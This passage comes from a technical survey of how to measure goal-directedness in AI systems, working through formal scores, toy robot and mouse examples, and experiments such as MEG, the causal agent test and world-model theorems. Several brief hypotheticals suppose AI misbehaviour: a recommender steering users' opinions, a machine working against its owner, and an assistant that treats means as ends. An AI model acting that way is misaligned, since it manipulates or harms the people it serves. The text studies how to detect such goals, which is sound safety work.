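Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, compares the length of a goal with the length of the programs that could serve it equally well. Let K stand for this length, measured as Kolmogorov complexity, and let U be a utility function on complete histories. The system's beliefs, written M, are a starting probability distribution over environments. The score of a policy π is the largest value, over all computable U and all M, of

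K(simplest policy that does at least as well as π) − K(U, M).

"At least as well" means an expected utility at least as high under the beliefs M. The score is high when a short description of goals and beliefs explains a policy that no short program could match.

Shah's utility function gives a score of about zero or less under this formula. The function is about as long as the policy it copies, and the first term can't be larger than the policy's length, because the policy does as well as itself. For the same reason, no computable policy can score much more than its own length. Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Only an uncomputable policy can have an infinite score. An example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly using a prior over all computable environments.

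The policy "go to cell 3 and stay" is a rough example. Specifying one of the robot's 243 policies takes log₂ 243 = 7.9 bits, and specifying one of five single-cell goals takes log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits. If the robot may start in any cell, no other policy achieves the goal as well, so the score is 7.9 − 2.3 = 5.6 bits when we ignore the beliefs and use these simple codes.

Kosoy also considers a variant that replaces the first term with the improbability that a randomly drawn policy does at least as well. The variant is Yudkowsky's optimization power applied to policies, minus the length of the goal. Suppose the robot goes to cell 3 from everywhere except cell 1, where it stays. Five of the 243 policies do at least as well when all starting cells are equally likely, so the robot gets log₂(243/5) − log₂ 5 = 3.3 bits, which is substantial credit for the attempt despite the fault.

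The formula scores a policy against the system's beliefs rather than its actual results. A robot whose map puts the clip machine in the wrong place can therefore score well, however few clips it makes. Similarly, AlphaGo can score well despite losing to AlphaZero if the beliefs cover many opponents, since few short programs would do as well against all of them. But a clumsy policy that simple programs can match gets a low score, however hard the system is trying.

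A reader of Kosoy's post raised a more serious problem. Search algorithms are short, and a short formula can specify an enormous amount of searching, so a program could pursue a goal extremely well and still score low because its description is short. Kosoy agreed, and regards the definition as a toy model to replace with one that accounts for computing time.

Kosoy had also conjectured that a perfectly agentic policy determines its utility function, apart from changes of scale. This turned out to be false, because if the policy never takes a certain action, we can set the utility to zero everywhere after that action and the policy is still optimal.

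This definition allows the widest range of goals of any here, since it covers every computable utility function on complete histories, but nobody can compute the score in general. Like other measures of description length, the score also depends on the programming language, and for a robot with 8-bit policies the difference between languages could be larger than the score itself.

### The odds that a reward produced the policy

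Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a score that is easier to compute. They defined a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting it by drawing a reward at random and then taking a policy that is optimal for that reward, divided by the probability of drawing it at random from all policies.

Suppose we draw a single goal cell, with each of the five equally likely. The policy "go to cell 3 and stay" results whenever we draw cell 3, so its probability is 1/5. A policy drawn at random is this one with probability 1/243. The ratio is

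(1/5) / (1/243) = 243/5 = 48.6,

or 5.6 bits. The number of bits is the same as in the calculation for Kosoy's definition, because a probability of 1/n corresponds to a code of log₂ n bits.

One wrong action can reduce this ratio to 0. The robot that stays in cell 1 but otherwise goes to cell 3 has a ratio of 0 because it is not optimal for any single cell. Xu and Rivera therefore also allow nearly optimal policies. If a wrong action replaces the right one with probability 0.1, independently in each cell, the faulty robot's ratio rises to 1.7 and the perfect robot's falls to 28.9.

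The ratio extends directly to general rewards on states or transitions. If each cell gets its own reward, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, "go to cell 3 and stay" is optimal with probability 0.18. For this to be optimal, cell 3 must have the highest reward, and it must beat each end cell by enough to make the journey worthwhile. The ratio is then 43.9, or 5.5 bits.

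The drawback is that mistakes start to look like preferences. The robot that stays in cell 1 is now optimal for rewards that make cell 1 almost as good as cell 3. Its ratio is about 2.3 if ties go to staying, with no allowance for errors. Xu and Rivera address this by favouring sparse rewards, which are zero in most places and so resemble a small set of goal states. One version of their score compares sparse rewards with random policies, and another compares them with unrestricted rewards.

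In larger environments, nobody can list all the rewards, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. They generate equal numbers of policies by the two methods and train the classifier to tell which method produced each. If it gives a policy a probability p of having come from a reward, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p). For the robot's ratio of 48.6, an ideal classifier would give p = 0.98.

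They first tried this on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, where the agent could always choose to stay put. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed put, which policies from rewards did less often. The next most useful was how many other states the policy could reach directly from those it visited. The robot example fits the first clue, because an optimal policy for cell 3 stays only there, while a random policy stays in one cell out of three on average. But the classifiers could not reliably separate sparse rewards from unrestricted ones. In less structured environments, the optimal policies for 10,000 random rewards were spread almost evenly over all policies, so there is little difference for a ratio to measure.

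The next test used Taxi, a standard exercise in which a program picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on unrestricted ones. Their classifiers learned to distinguish the two groups but did less well on new policies. When Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in a trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers' rating of it hardly changed. The rating also stayed the same when they scrambled the actions, preserving only where the taxi stood still. The classifiers had apparently learned to recognize how often the taxi stayed still rather than whether it was pursuing a goal. Xu and Rivera report these results as evidence against their classifiers and call the Taxi experiments inconclusive.

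They also adapted the idea to Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter language model from Meta. They fine-tuned copies of the model on mathematics problems, using either every token (a word or part of a word) in each answer as a dense reward or one token chosen at random as a sparse reward. They then trained a classifier on the internal activations of these copies and used it to rank copies fine-tuned on a different set of problems. It rated the copies trained on one token as the most sparse, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then those trained on all tokens.

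This is evidence that the amount of feedback leaves a recognizable trace inside a model, but not yet evidence about goals, because nobody had shown independently that the copies trained on one token were more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they lack an independent measure of goal-directedness to compare against, and that the classifier may be detecting other features of the fine-tuning.

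## Measure how well a goal predicts behaviour

Dennett accepts talk of goals when it helps us predict what a system will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A system scores highly for a goal if assuming it has that goal predicts its choices much better than assuming it acts at random. Random action is the only alternative explanation, so MEG has no equivalent of the devices that Orseau and colleagues compared with agents.

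### Treating a variable as a decision

In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. It observes where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. The model has three variables: the cheese's position S, the mouse's move D, and the result T. Arrows show that S affects D, and that S and D both affect T. Adding a probability table for each variable makes this a causal Bayesian network, which can also be used to calculate the effects of forcing a variable to take some value.

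To examine a possible goal, the observer marks D as a decision and adds a utility that depends on T, which makes the model a causal influence diagram. The utility is a hypothesis about the mouse, and adding it doesn't change the mouse's behaviour. An MDP is a special case of a causal influence diagram, with one decision and one utility at each step.

### The most random policy at each level of success

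The observer needs to know how a mouse with that utility would behave. Predicting the best move every time would rule out any agent that makes mistakes. For each achievable level of expected utility, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible.

They measure randomness by entropy, which for a single choice is −Σ p log p, summed over the options. It is 0 when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Suppose a mouse gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time. It might always succeed when the cheese is on the left and 60 per cent of the time when it is on the right, which gives an average entropy of 0.34. Or it might succeed 80 per cent of the time on either side, which gives 0.50. The second policy is the better model of a mouse that wants cheese, because the first has a bias to the left that wanting cheese doesn't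 explain.

For a single decision, the most random policy at a given expected utility chooses each action a with probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of a).

The number β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the better actions become more likely. When β is negative, worse actions are more likely than better ones. These policies and their counterparts for longer tasks are called soft-optimal.

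Let M be the set of these model policies, one for each level of expected utility, and let |D| be the number of options at decision D. The score of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over m in M of E_π[ Σ_D ( log m(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

The first logarithm measures how well the model predicts the system's action, and the second measures how well a random guess does. The formula adds up the difference over all decisions, averages it over the system's behaviour, and uses the model that predicts best. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

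### The score of the mouse

Suppose the utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The model mouse moves towards it with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), and setting this equal to 0.8 gives

e^(2β) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so β = ½ log 4 = log 2 ≈ 0.69.

The score is then

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log ½ = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats.

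A mouse that always gets the cheese fits an infinite β and scores 0.69. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

The model comes from Brian Ziebart's work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. Researchers who already have a utility function often put it straight into Ziebart's formula, which fixes β at 1. For the perfect mouse, the average log probability of its moves is then −0.13. Doubling the utility raises this to −0.018, so the mouse would seem keener on cheese even though its preferences haven't changed. In MEG, doubling the utility halves the best β, so the predictions stay the same.

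### Proved properties

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG stays the same when we add a constant to the utility or multiply it by any number except zero. Policies that had equal expected utility still do, so the set of most random policies doesn't change. So MEG avoids the problem Wentworth found in Shimi's explanation score, which changed with the choice of zero point.

They also prove that the score is never negative, because the uniformly random policy is always one of the models. The most it can be is the sum of log |D| over all decisions, and a policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal one. For a robot with six moves and three options each time, the maximum is 6 log 3 = 6.59 nats. A robot that goes straight from cell 3 to cell 5 and keeps pressing right scores less for the goal of making clips. In cell 5, staying and pressing right are equally good, so the goal predicts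 each of the last four moves with a probability of only one half. The score is

6 log 3 − 4 log 2 = 3.82 nats, or 5.51 bits.

This equals Yudkowsky's measure of the optimization power of five clips, with random moves as the baseline. In an environment without chance, a perfect run always scores the negative log of the probability that random moves would do as well.

The third property is that a system scores 0 for any utility its decisions cannot affect, because every policy then has the same expected utility and the only model is the random policy. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* questions this case with the example of a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Wandering about is then as good a way to get cheese as any other, so the definition seems to make every agent goal-directed towards things outside its influence. The paper accepts that MEG gives 0 here, but argues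 that all behaviours then count as equally goal-directed. A score of 0 is better understood as no evidence either way. This is reasonable for most mice in such a maze, though it misses a mouse that is really searching for cheese.

The critique also replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. The score is again 0 if the utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, but it can be positive if the model also includes how long the mouse takes to get there.

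Since multiplying by −1 doesn't change the score, a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets 0.69, the same as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues consider this reasonable, because both results are equally unlikely to be accidents. For readers who disagree, they suggest multiplying MEG by the sign of

E_π[U] − E_random[U],

which makes the score negative for any policy that does worse than random. The signed version is closer to what people mean by having a goal. The unsigned version would be more useful to someone who wants to notice a machine that is working hard against its owner.

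### Computing the score over many steps

In a longer task, the model's choice now has to allow for its own mistakes later. Soft value iteration does this by working backwards from the last step. The value of action a in state s at step t is

Q_t(s, a) = E[ U_t + (1/β) log Σ_a′ exp(β Q_t+1(s′, a′)) ],

where s′ is the next state. Ordinary value iteration would use only the best later action, while this sum includes every later action and gives the better ones more weight. The model then chooses a with probability proportional to exp(βQ_t(s, a)).

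Suppose the robot is in cell 4 with two moves left, the utility is 1 for each step in cell 5, and β = log 2. Each clip then doubles the weight of a possible future:

- Moving left leads to cell 3, where no last move makes a clip, so the weight is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.
- Staying in cell 4 leaves one last move that makes a clip, so the weight is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.
- Moving right makes a clip at once, and two of the three last moves make another, so the weight is 2 × (1 + 2 + 2) = 10.

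The model moves left with probability 3/17, stays with probability 4/17 and moves right with probability 10/17.

The algorithm then has to find the best β. The slope of the prediction score as β changes is

E_π[U] − E_model[U],

so the algorithm raises β when the system does better than the model and lowers it when the system does worse. The score has a single peak, so this search can't get stuck at a lower one. Take a robot that always makes four clips in seven steps from cell 3. A random robot makes 0.81 on average, so β rises from 0 until the model also averages four clips, at about 1.18. The score is then 1.83 nats. For a robot that makes five clips, the most possible, β rises for ever but the score approaches 3.82.

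To measure MEG, the observer must be able to run policies other than the system's own in the environment, to find out what the model policies would achieve. The observer doesn't have to write down a causal model of the environment, and can use recorded runs of the system instead of its policy.

### Success still determines the score

Every policy scores 0 at β = 0, and from there the slope depends on the system's policy only through its expected utility. Two policies with the same expected utility therefore have the same MEG for that utility. The mouse with a bias to the left and the mouse without it both get 0.19, although the biased mouse's moves are easier to predict.

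For a known utility, MEG therefore measures performance on a scale that reflects how hard it would be to match by chance. It resembles Garrabrant's measure of optimization, with random behaviour as the baseline and the divergence taken in the opposite direction.

This is a serious drawback for scoring attempts separately from success. The robot that moves right everywhere except in cell 3 starts in that cell, so it never makes a clip. Its signed score for clips is −0.41, the same as for a robot that deliberately keeps out of cell 5. If the first robot were equally likely to start in any cell, it would average 2.6 clips, against 1.4 for a random robot, and its score would be positive. But the robot with the wrong map, which goes to cell 1 to make clips, does worse than a random robot from most starting cells. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a similar example of a pizza drone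 whose map marks a motorway as the delivery address, and treats beliefs as something to define and measure alongside goals. MEG includes what the agent observes but has no separate term for what it believes.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates effort from ability by first estimating what the system is capable of. It scores performance on a scale from 0, for a policy that uses none of its capabilities, to 1, for full use of them. If the robot is capable of four clips on average but makes three, it gets

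(3 − 0.81) / (4 − 0.81) = 0.69.

A weak agent that does its best gets 1, and an agent that does worse than random gets a negative score. The method depends on a good estimate of capability, and a score above 1 shows that the estimate was wrong.

### When the utility is unknown

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. For such cases, they define MEG for a class of utility functions as the highest score of any function in the class.

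The observer can also name target variables and allow every utility function of them. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three such functions, ignoring scale and shift: the mouse wants the cheese, avoids it or doesn't care. The targets must include something the decisions affect, but can include other things too. For a robot that goes to whichever cell its owner names, the targets should include the owner's instruction, because no preference about cells alone would predict its moves well.

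The observer also leaves the actions themselves out of the targets to avoid trivial goals. If the targets included them, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score.

In larger problems, the class can be a neural network that takes a state and returns its utility. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters θ as well as β, using the slope

E_π[∇U] − E_model[∇U],

where ∇U is the change in utility for a small change in θ. This raises the utility of states that the system visits more often than the model does. With a neural network there may be several peaks, so the search can stop at a lower one, and the result is only a lower bound on MEG.

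Leaving the utility open gives some credit to failed attempts, but often for the wrong goal. The robot with the wrong map scores well because the goal of being in cell 1 predicts its moves. A broken robot that never leaves cell 3 scores even higher. If the observer models it as having three options at each step, staying is the only optimal move for the goal of being in cell 3, so it gets the maximum of 6.59 nats. The working clip-maker that keeps pressing right cannot get more than 3.82 nats under any utility over cells. Orseau and colleagues could explain the broken robot by adding the device "never move", but MEG compares goals only with random action, so any consistent behaviour that fits some goal looks goal-directed.

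### Goals that stand in for later ones

Suppose the robot's clips go into a crate that a lorry will deliver next week, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the lorry loses the whole crate. A robot that wants as many delivered clips as possible behaves just like one that wants a full crate tonight. MacDermott and colleagues call the full crate a pseudo-terminal goal, because it is a means to something else but looks like an end in itself.

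Their theorem concerns a later target T and a set of earlier variables S. If the decisions tell us nothing more about T once we know S, then MEG for T is at most MEG for S. The proof has three steps:

1. For any utility U_T of the later target, define the utility of an earlier result s as the average that it leads to: U_S(s) = Σ_t P(t | s) U_T(t). In the example, n clips in the crate are worth 0.9n.
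2. The probabilities P(t | s) don't depend on the policy, so every policy has the same expected utility under U_S as under U_T.
3. The two utilities therefore have the same most random policies. Every model available for T is also available for S, so the best prediction for S is at least as good.

An observer therefore doesn't have to wait years to detect a system with a long-range goal. A system that is goal-directed towards next week's results is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's. But the variables for tomorrow must include everything through which today's decisions affect next week's results. If the robot also spends time oiling the machine, the observer has to include the machine's condition as well as the number of clips in the crate.

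A goal can predict behaviour well without being something the agent cares about, so tomorrow's crate can score highly even if the agent is completely indifferent to whether it arrives. This matters to anyone who wants to help the agent as well as predict its behaviour. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. The paper constructs an environment in which an assistant that mistakes means for ends produces very bad outcomes.

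### Two experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. For the unknown-utility score, they used a neural network over states with one hidden layer of 256 units.

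In the first experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy but took a random action with probability ε. MacDermott and colleagues tried nine values of ε, six of which appear here.

| Probability of a random action | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

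Both scores fall almost to 0 as the agent becomes more random, as they should. The gap between the columns is more surprising. At ε = 0.1, the agent still takes the best action more than 90 per cent of the time, yet its score using the true reward is less than a tenth of its score using the network.

The two kinds of policy probably make different kinds of mistake. A soft-optimal agent rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas this agent's random steps are as likely to go towards the cliff as away from it. Its average reward is therefore low, and the model has to become much more random everywhere to match it. The network can learn a utility function that penalises these mistakes less. MEG therefore depends on an assumption about how agents fail, even though maximum entropy was meant to minimise assumptions. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) counts maximum entropy among the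 principles that an observer must choose before deciding whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed.

The second experiment kept the agent optimal and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four along the top row and back column.

| Length of the goal region | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
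| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-utility score halves as the goal grows, though it rises slightly at the last step. More policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's moves just as well and is harder to satisfy by chance.

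In the first row, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score. If the network can represent the true reward, the best score among the utilities it can represent should be at least 37.8, so the search probably didn't find the best utility. MacDermott and colleagues ran these small tests on a laptop and call them preliminary.

The five-cell robot shows why the preference for narrow goals can mislead. If the robot stays in cell 3 for six moves, it scores 1.12 nats for the goal of staying in cells 2 to 4, because random moves would achieve this about a third of the time. It scores 6.59 nats for the goal of being in cell 3. When the utility is not specified, MEG selects the narrower goal, even if the robot's designer only wanted to keep it in cells 2 to 4 and staying still was the simplest way to do so.

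### The five goals again

The general definition of MEG allows any utility, including one that scores a whole run. The algorithm is more limited, because the utility at each step in its MDPs depends only on the current state. The table shows what the state must contain for each of the five goals that sets of target states could not express. It also gives the known-utility score of a robot that starts in cell 3 and achieves the goal perfectly over six moves.

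| Goal | What the state must contain | Chance that random moves do as well | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make as many clips as possible | Cell | 16/729 | 3.82 |
| Stay between cells 2 and 4 | Cell, and perhaps a mark for past lapses | 239/729 | 1.12 |
| Never enter cell 1 | Cell, and perhaps a mark for past lapses | 483/729 | 0.41 |
| Touch cell 1 and then cell 5 | Cell and a mark for having touched cell 1 | 1/729 | 6.59 |
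| Make one clip every second step | Cell and the previous step's output | 1/729 | 6.59 |

These requirements are the same as those for Markov rewards. The mark for past lapses is needed only if a single lapse makes the whole run a failure.

The scores depend heavily on how difficult each goal is. A robot that reliably keeps out of cell 1 scores only 0.41, because two thirds of random robots would also keep out of it over the same period. Its score rises if the observer watches for longer. Comparing scores between goals therefore doesn't show which goal a robot pursues more strongly.

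Enlarging the state can also allow trivial goals again, as adding a clock does, so the observer should add only the memory that the suspected goal requires. MEG still cannot represent a limit on risk, whatever the state contains, because it describes goals by expected utility.

### Related models of language model agents

MacDermott and colleagues planned to apply MEG to utilities that take a neural network's hidden activations as input, so that the measure would draw on more than behaviour. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, fitted a similar model but started from inverse reinforcement learning instead of MEG. They studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in a grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The state included the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open.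 With the key and door information included, the task depends only on the present state despite its fixed order, and the 39 walkable cells become 142 possible states.

Okcu and colleagues averaged the language model's activations for each state and used a weighted sum of these averages as the state's value. Their model of the agent chooses each of the four moves with probability proportional to exp(value of the next state). They fitted the weights to the agent's 3,194 decisions in 200 runs. On held-out decisions, their model of the agent predicted 29.2 per cent of moves before the agent had reasoned about its choice and 45.2 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. It did substantially better when trained on the moves of an optimal planner.

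The values are less informative about goals than MEG's utilities, because the model looks only one step ahead. To predict that the agent moves to a cell next to the key, the model must give that cell a high value, even if the agent wants the key only to get through the door. With soft value iteration, a single reward at the goal could explain all of these moves.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had earlier studied the same language model in similar grids. They describe MEG as one of several behavioural measures, and warn that consistent failure on such measures may reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. They found that the agent's moves matched an optimal policy less often as the grids became larger and more crowded with walls. A score based on performance alone would make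 the agent look less goal-directed in the harder grids, even if it was trying just as hard.

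## Test the goal in changed environments and inside the system

Moving the clip machine, as described earlier, distinguishes a robot that seeks the machine from one that follows the rule "move right", and it also separates their MEG scores for making clips. Over seven steps from cell 3, both robots score 3.82 nats when the machine is in cell 5. When the machine is in cell 1, the first robot still scores 3.82, but the second makes no clips and gets a signed score of −0.41, although nothing about the robot has changed.

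An observer can score the robots on both layouts together. If the machine is equally likely to be at either end, the rule-follower averages 2.5 clips, while a random robot averages 0.81. The model policy that also averages 2.5 clips has β ≈ 0.59, which gives the rule-follower a MEG of 0.55 nats. The clip-seeker's MEG is still 3.82 nats. These figures depend on how often each layout occurs. If the machine is in cell 5 nine times out of ten, the rule-follower's MEG rises to 2.53 nats.

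However, the goal of being in cell 5 predicts the rule-follower's behaviour equally well wherever the machine is. Moving the machine therefore shows that getting clips isn't this robot's goal, but not whether it has another goal. To find out, we have to change what its commands do, for example by reversing the motors so that the command "right" moves it left. The table gives the command that each robot sends in cell 3 if it knows about the change.

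| Change | Rule-follower | Robot that wants to be in cell 5 | Clip-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | right | right | right |
| Machine moved to cell 1 | right | right | left |
| Motors reversed | right | left | left |
| Both changes | right | left | right |

Making both changes at once would be a poor test on its own, because the clip-seeker and the rule-follower then send the same command.

### Goals and habits

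Psychologists use a similar test, called reward devaluation, to tell goals from habits. An animal learns to work for an outcome, the outcome stops being rewarding, and the experimenter checks whether the animal keeps working for it. Abel and Ho give the example of moving the water in a maze. If a rat stops going to the old location after minimal training, researchers take this as evidence that a goal was guiding it.

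In a common laboratory version, a rat learns to press a lever for food and later falls ill after eating the same food somewhere else. The rat then returns to the lever but gets no food, so it cannot discover there that the food now makes it ill. If it presses less than a rat that never fell ill, it must be combining the knowledge that the lever produces this food with the knowledge that the food is bad. If it presses just as much, the pressing is a habit.

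The limit on training matters because habits also change with enough practice. A robot that stores one value for each of its 15 combinations of cell and move must revise those values through experience when the machine's location changes. A robot that plans on a map only has to correct the machine's position. Both may eventually reach the machine, but the planner does so without relearning.

A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one, because the animal may have acted from habit or may not have noticed the change. The result also applies only to the behaviour tested, since the same person can drive to work out of habit and plan a holiday carefully.

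### Nearly identical policies with different scores

MEG averages over the situations a system's own policy leads to. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can therefore get arbitrarily different scores, for example if they differ only in what they do at the start.

Suppose a robot starts in a hall with two one-way doors, each leading to cell 3 of a separate five-cell line with a clip machine in cell 5. The robot's policy is to take the right-hand door. It makes clips perfectly on the right-hand line and would move at random on the left-hand line. A second robot has the same policy, except that it takes the left-hand door. After six moves on the line, the first robot has a MEG of 3.82 nats for clips and the second has 0. Each further move adds log 3 − log 2 = 0.41 nats to the first robot's score and nothing to the second's, so the gap grows without limit.

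Starting both robots in every cell and in the hall would bring their scores close together, because the policies agree everywhere except in the hall. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a more general remedy, applying MEG to behaviour under interventions, but leave it to future work. A true goal should still predict what the system does after a change, while a spurious one may have fitted only because it was correlated with the true goal.

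### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would set them differently if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

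Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slides the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows this should go left.

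To describe such experiments, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable in the causal model with a mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the rule for where the cheese goes, and the mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule. The mouse can learn about a change in a mechanism if the change lasts through many trials, but moving the cheese in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning gives it no chance to adapt.

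The test then has five steps:

1. Choose the variables, and find a way to measure and set each variable and each mechanism.
2. For every pair, vary one member while holding everything else except the other member fixed. If the other responds, draw an arrow to it. In the example, the mouse's decision rule responds both to the ice and to the placing of the cheese.
3. For each arrow between two mechanisms, take the variable whose mechanism was varied and cut its effects on everything downstream. If where the mouse ends up no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adapting to the ice. Its position was therefore only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so the mouse's response to the placing of the cheese remains.
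4. Now cut the effects of the variable that responds. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, a mouse that acts for the sake of cheese should stop adapting to where the cheese is. If it still adapts, the response has some other cause and the arrow doesn't count.
5. For each arrow that passes both checks, label the variable at its start a utility and the variable at its end a decision. Decisions and utilities connected by such arrows belong to the same agent.

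For the five-cell robot, this procedure shows what the goal is as well as whether there is one. If the variables are the robot's command, its position and its clips, the procedure labels none of the rule-follower's variables as a decision. It labels clips as the clip-seeker's utility. The robot whose goal is cell 5 adapts to reversed motors even when its position has no effect on clips, so the procedure labels its position as the utility. The procedure also identifies the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, which Flint's definition of an optimizing system left open.

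Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels everything correctly under five assumptions. The most demanding is that agents act optimally after every change. They must also break ties consistently, and only decision variables may adapt for the sake of their consequences. The experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes. Each decision must be able to affect its agent's utility, and different agents must not share a utility.

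The last assumption fails when a person and a robot assistant want the same thing, and the procedure attributes all their decisions to one agent. The procedure can also overlook an agent. If A's choice affects only B's utility and B's choice affects only A's, the procedure treats A's choice as an ordinary chance event, even though A could benefit by influencing how B decides.

Leaving variables out of the model also changes the labels. If the observer leaves out clips, the clip-seeker's position gets labelled as its utility. If the observer leaves out a decision, a variable it directly affects may be labelled as the decision instead.

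Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an installed thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement learning system counts as an agent while it trains, but the policy it produces generally does not once its weights are fixed. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This view is less helpful to someone deciding whether to switch on a finished machine.

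A finished policy can still respond to changes that reach it as inputs. For example, the mouse used to introduce MEG sees where the cheese is and goes there. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the causal test finds no agent in this example if the cheese's position is an ordinary variable, but finds one if the observer relabels the position as a mechanism, even though the causal structure is the same. This is a serious objection because nothing in the definition determines which variables are mechanisms. They also object that the test gives only a yes or no answer and is theoretical rather than practical, but they count its use of interventions as an advantage over MEG.

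The test can still expose mistakes in a safety analysis. Suppose a recommender system is rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, not for real clicks. If the user model is built from past data about how people responded to recommendations, a change in how recommendations affect opinions changes the model, and the retrained system recommends different things. By the causal test, the system adapts to its influence on people, although an earlier analysis concluded that it has no incentive to change their opinions. Its designers therefore can't assume that this influence is accidental.

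### What success at many goals requires

The causal test is to change the environment and see whether the policy adapts. One can instead keep the environment fixed and give the system many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a system which achieves these goals well enough must have a policy that encodes how its environment works.

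Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent fully observes the state, and its policy is deterministic, taking a history and a goal and returning an action. The goals are the temporal-logic goals described earlier. Richens and colleagues present them as a class of simple goals that a general agent should be able to handle, not as a complete definition of goal-directed behaviour.

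They also don't require perfection. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If P is the true probability of some transition, an observer can then compute an estimate P̂ from the policy alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the robot whose wheels slip one time in ten, the command "right" moves it from cell 3 to cell 4 with probability 0.9. If the robot handles goals of depth 101 without avoidable failures, the probability it encodes for this move can be off by at most √(0.18/100) ≈ 0.042. If it succeeds only half as often as possible, the error can be up to 0.06. At depth 10,001 the two limits fall to 0.0042 and 0.006, so even an agent that succeeds half as often as possible must encode accurate probabilities if it keeps up that rate on very long goals.

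The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two mutually exclusive goals. Suppose the robot must try to move right from cell 3 on 100 occasions, returning to cell 3 each time. It can aim either for at most r successes or for more than r, and the observer can tell from its actions which it has chosen. When r is small, "more than r" is the better choice. As the observer raises r, a perfect agent switches to "at most r" when r reaches the median number of successes. Here it switches at 90, so by the formula that Richens and colleagues give for the median, the probability of success is between 90/101 and 91/101, or 0.891 and 0.901. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much, because a large error would mean choosing a clearly worse option.

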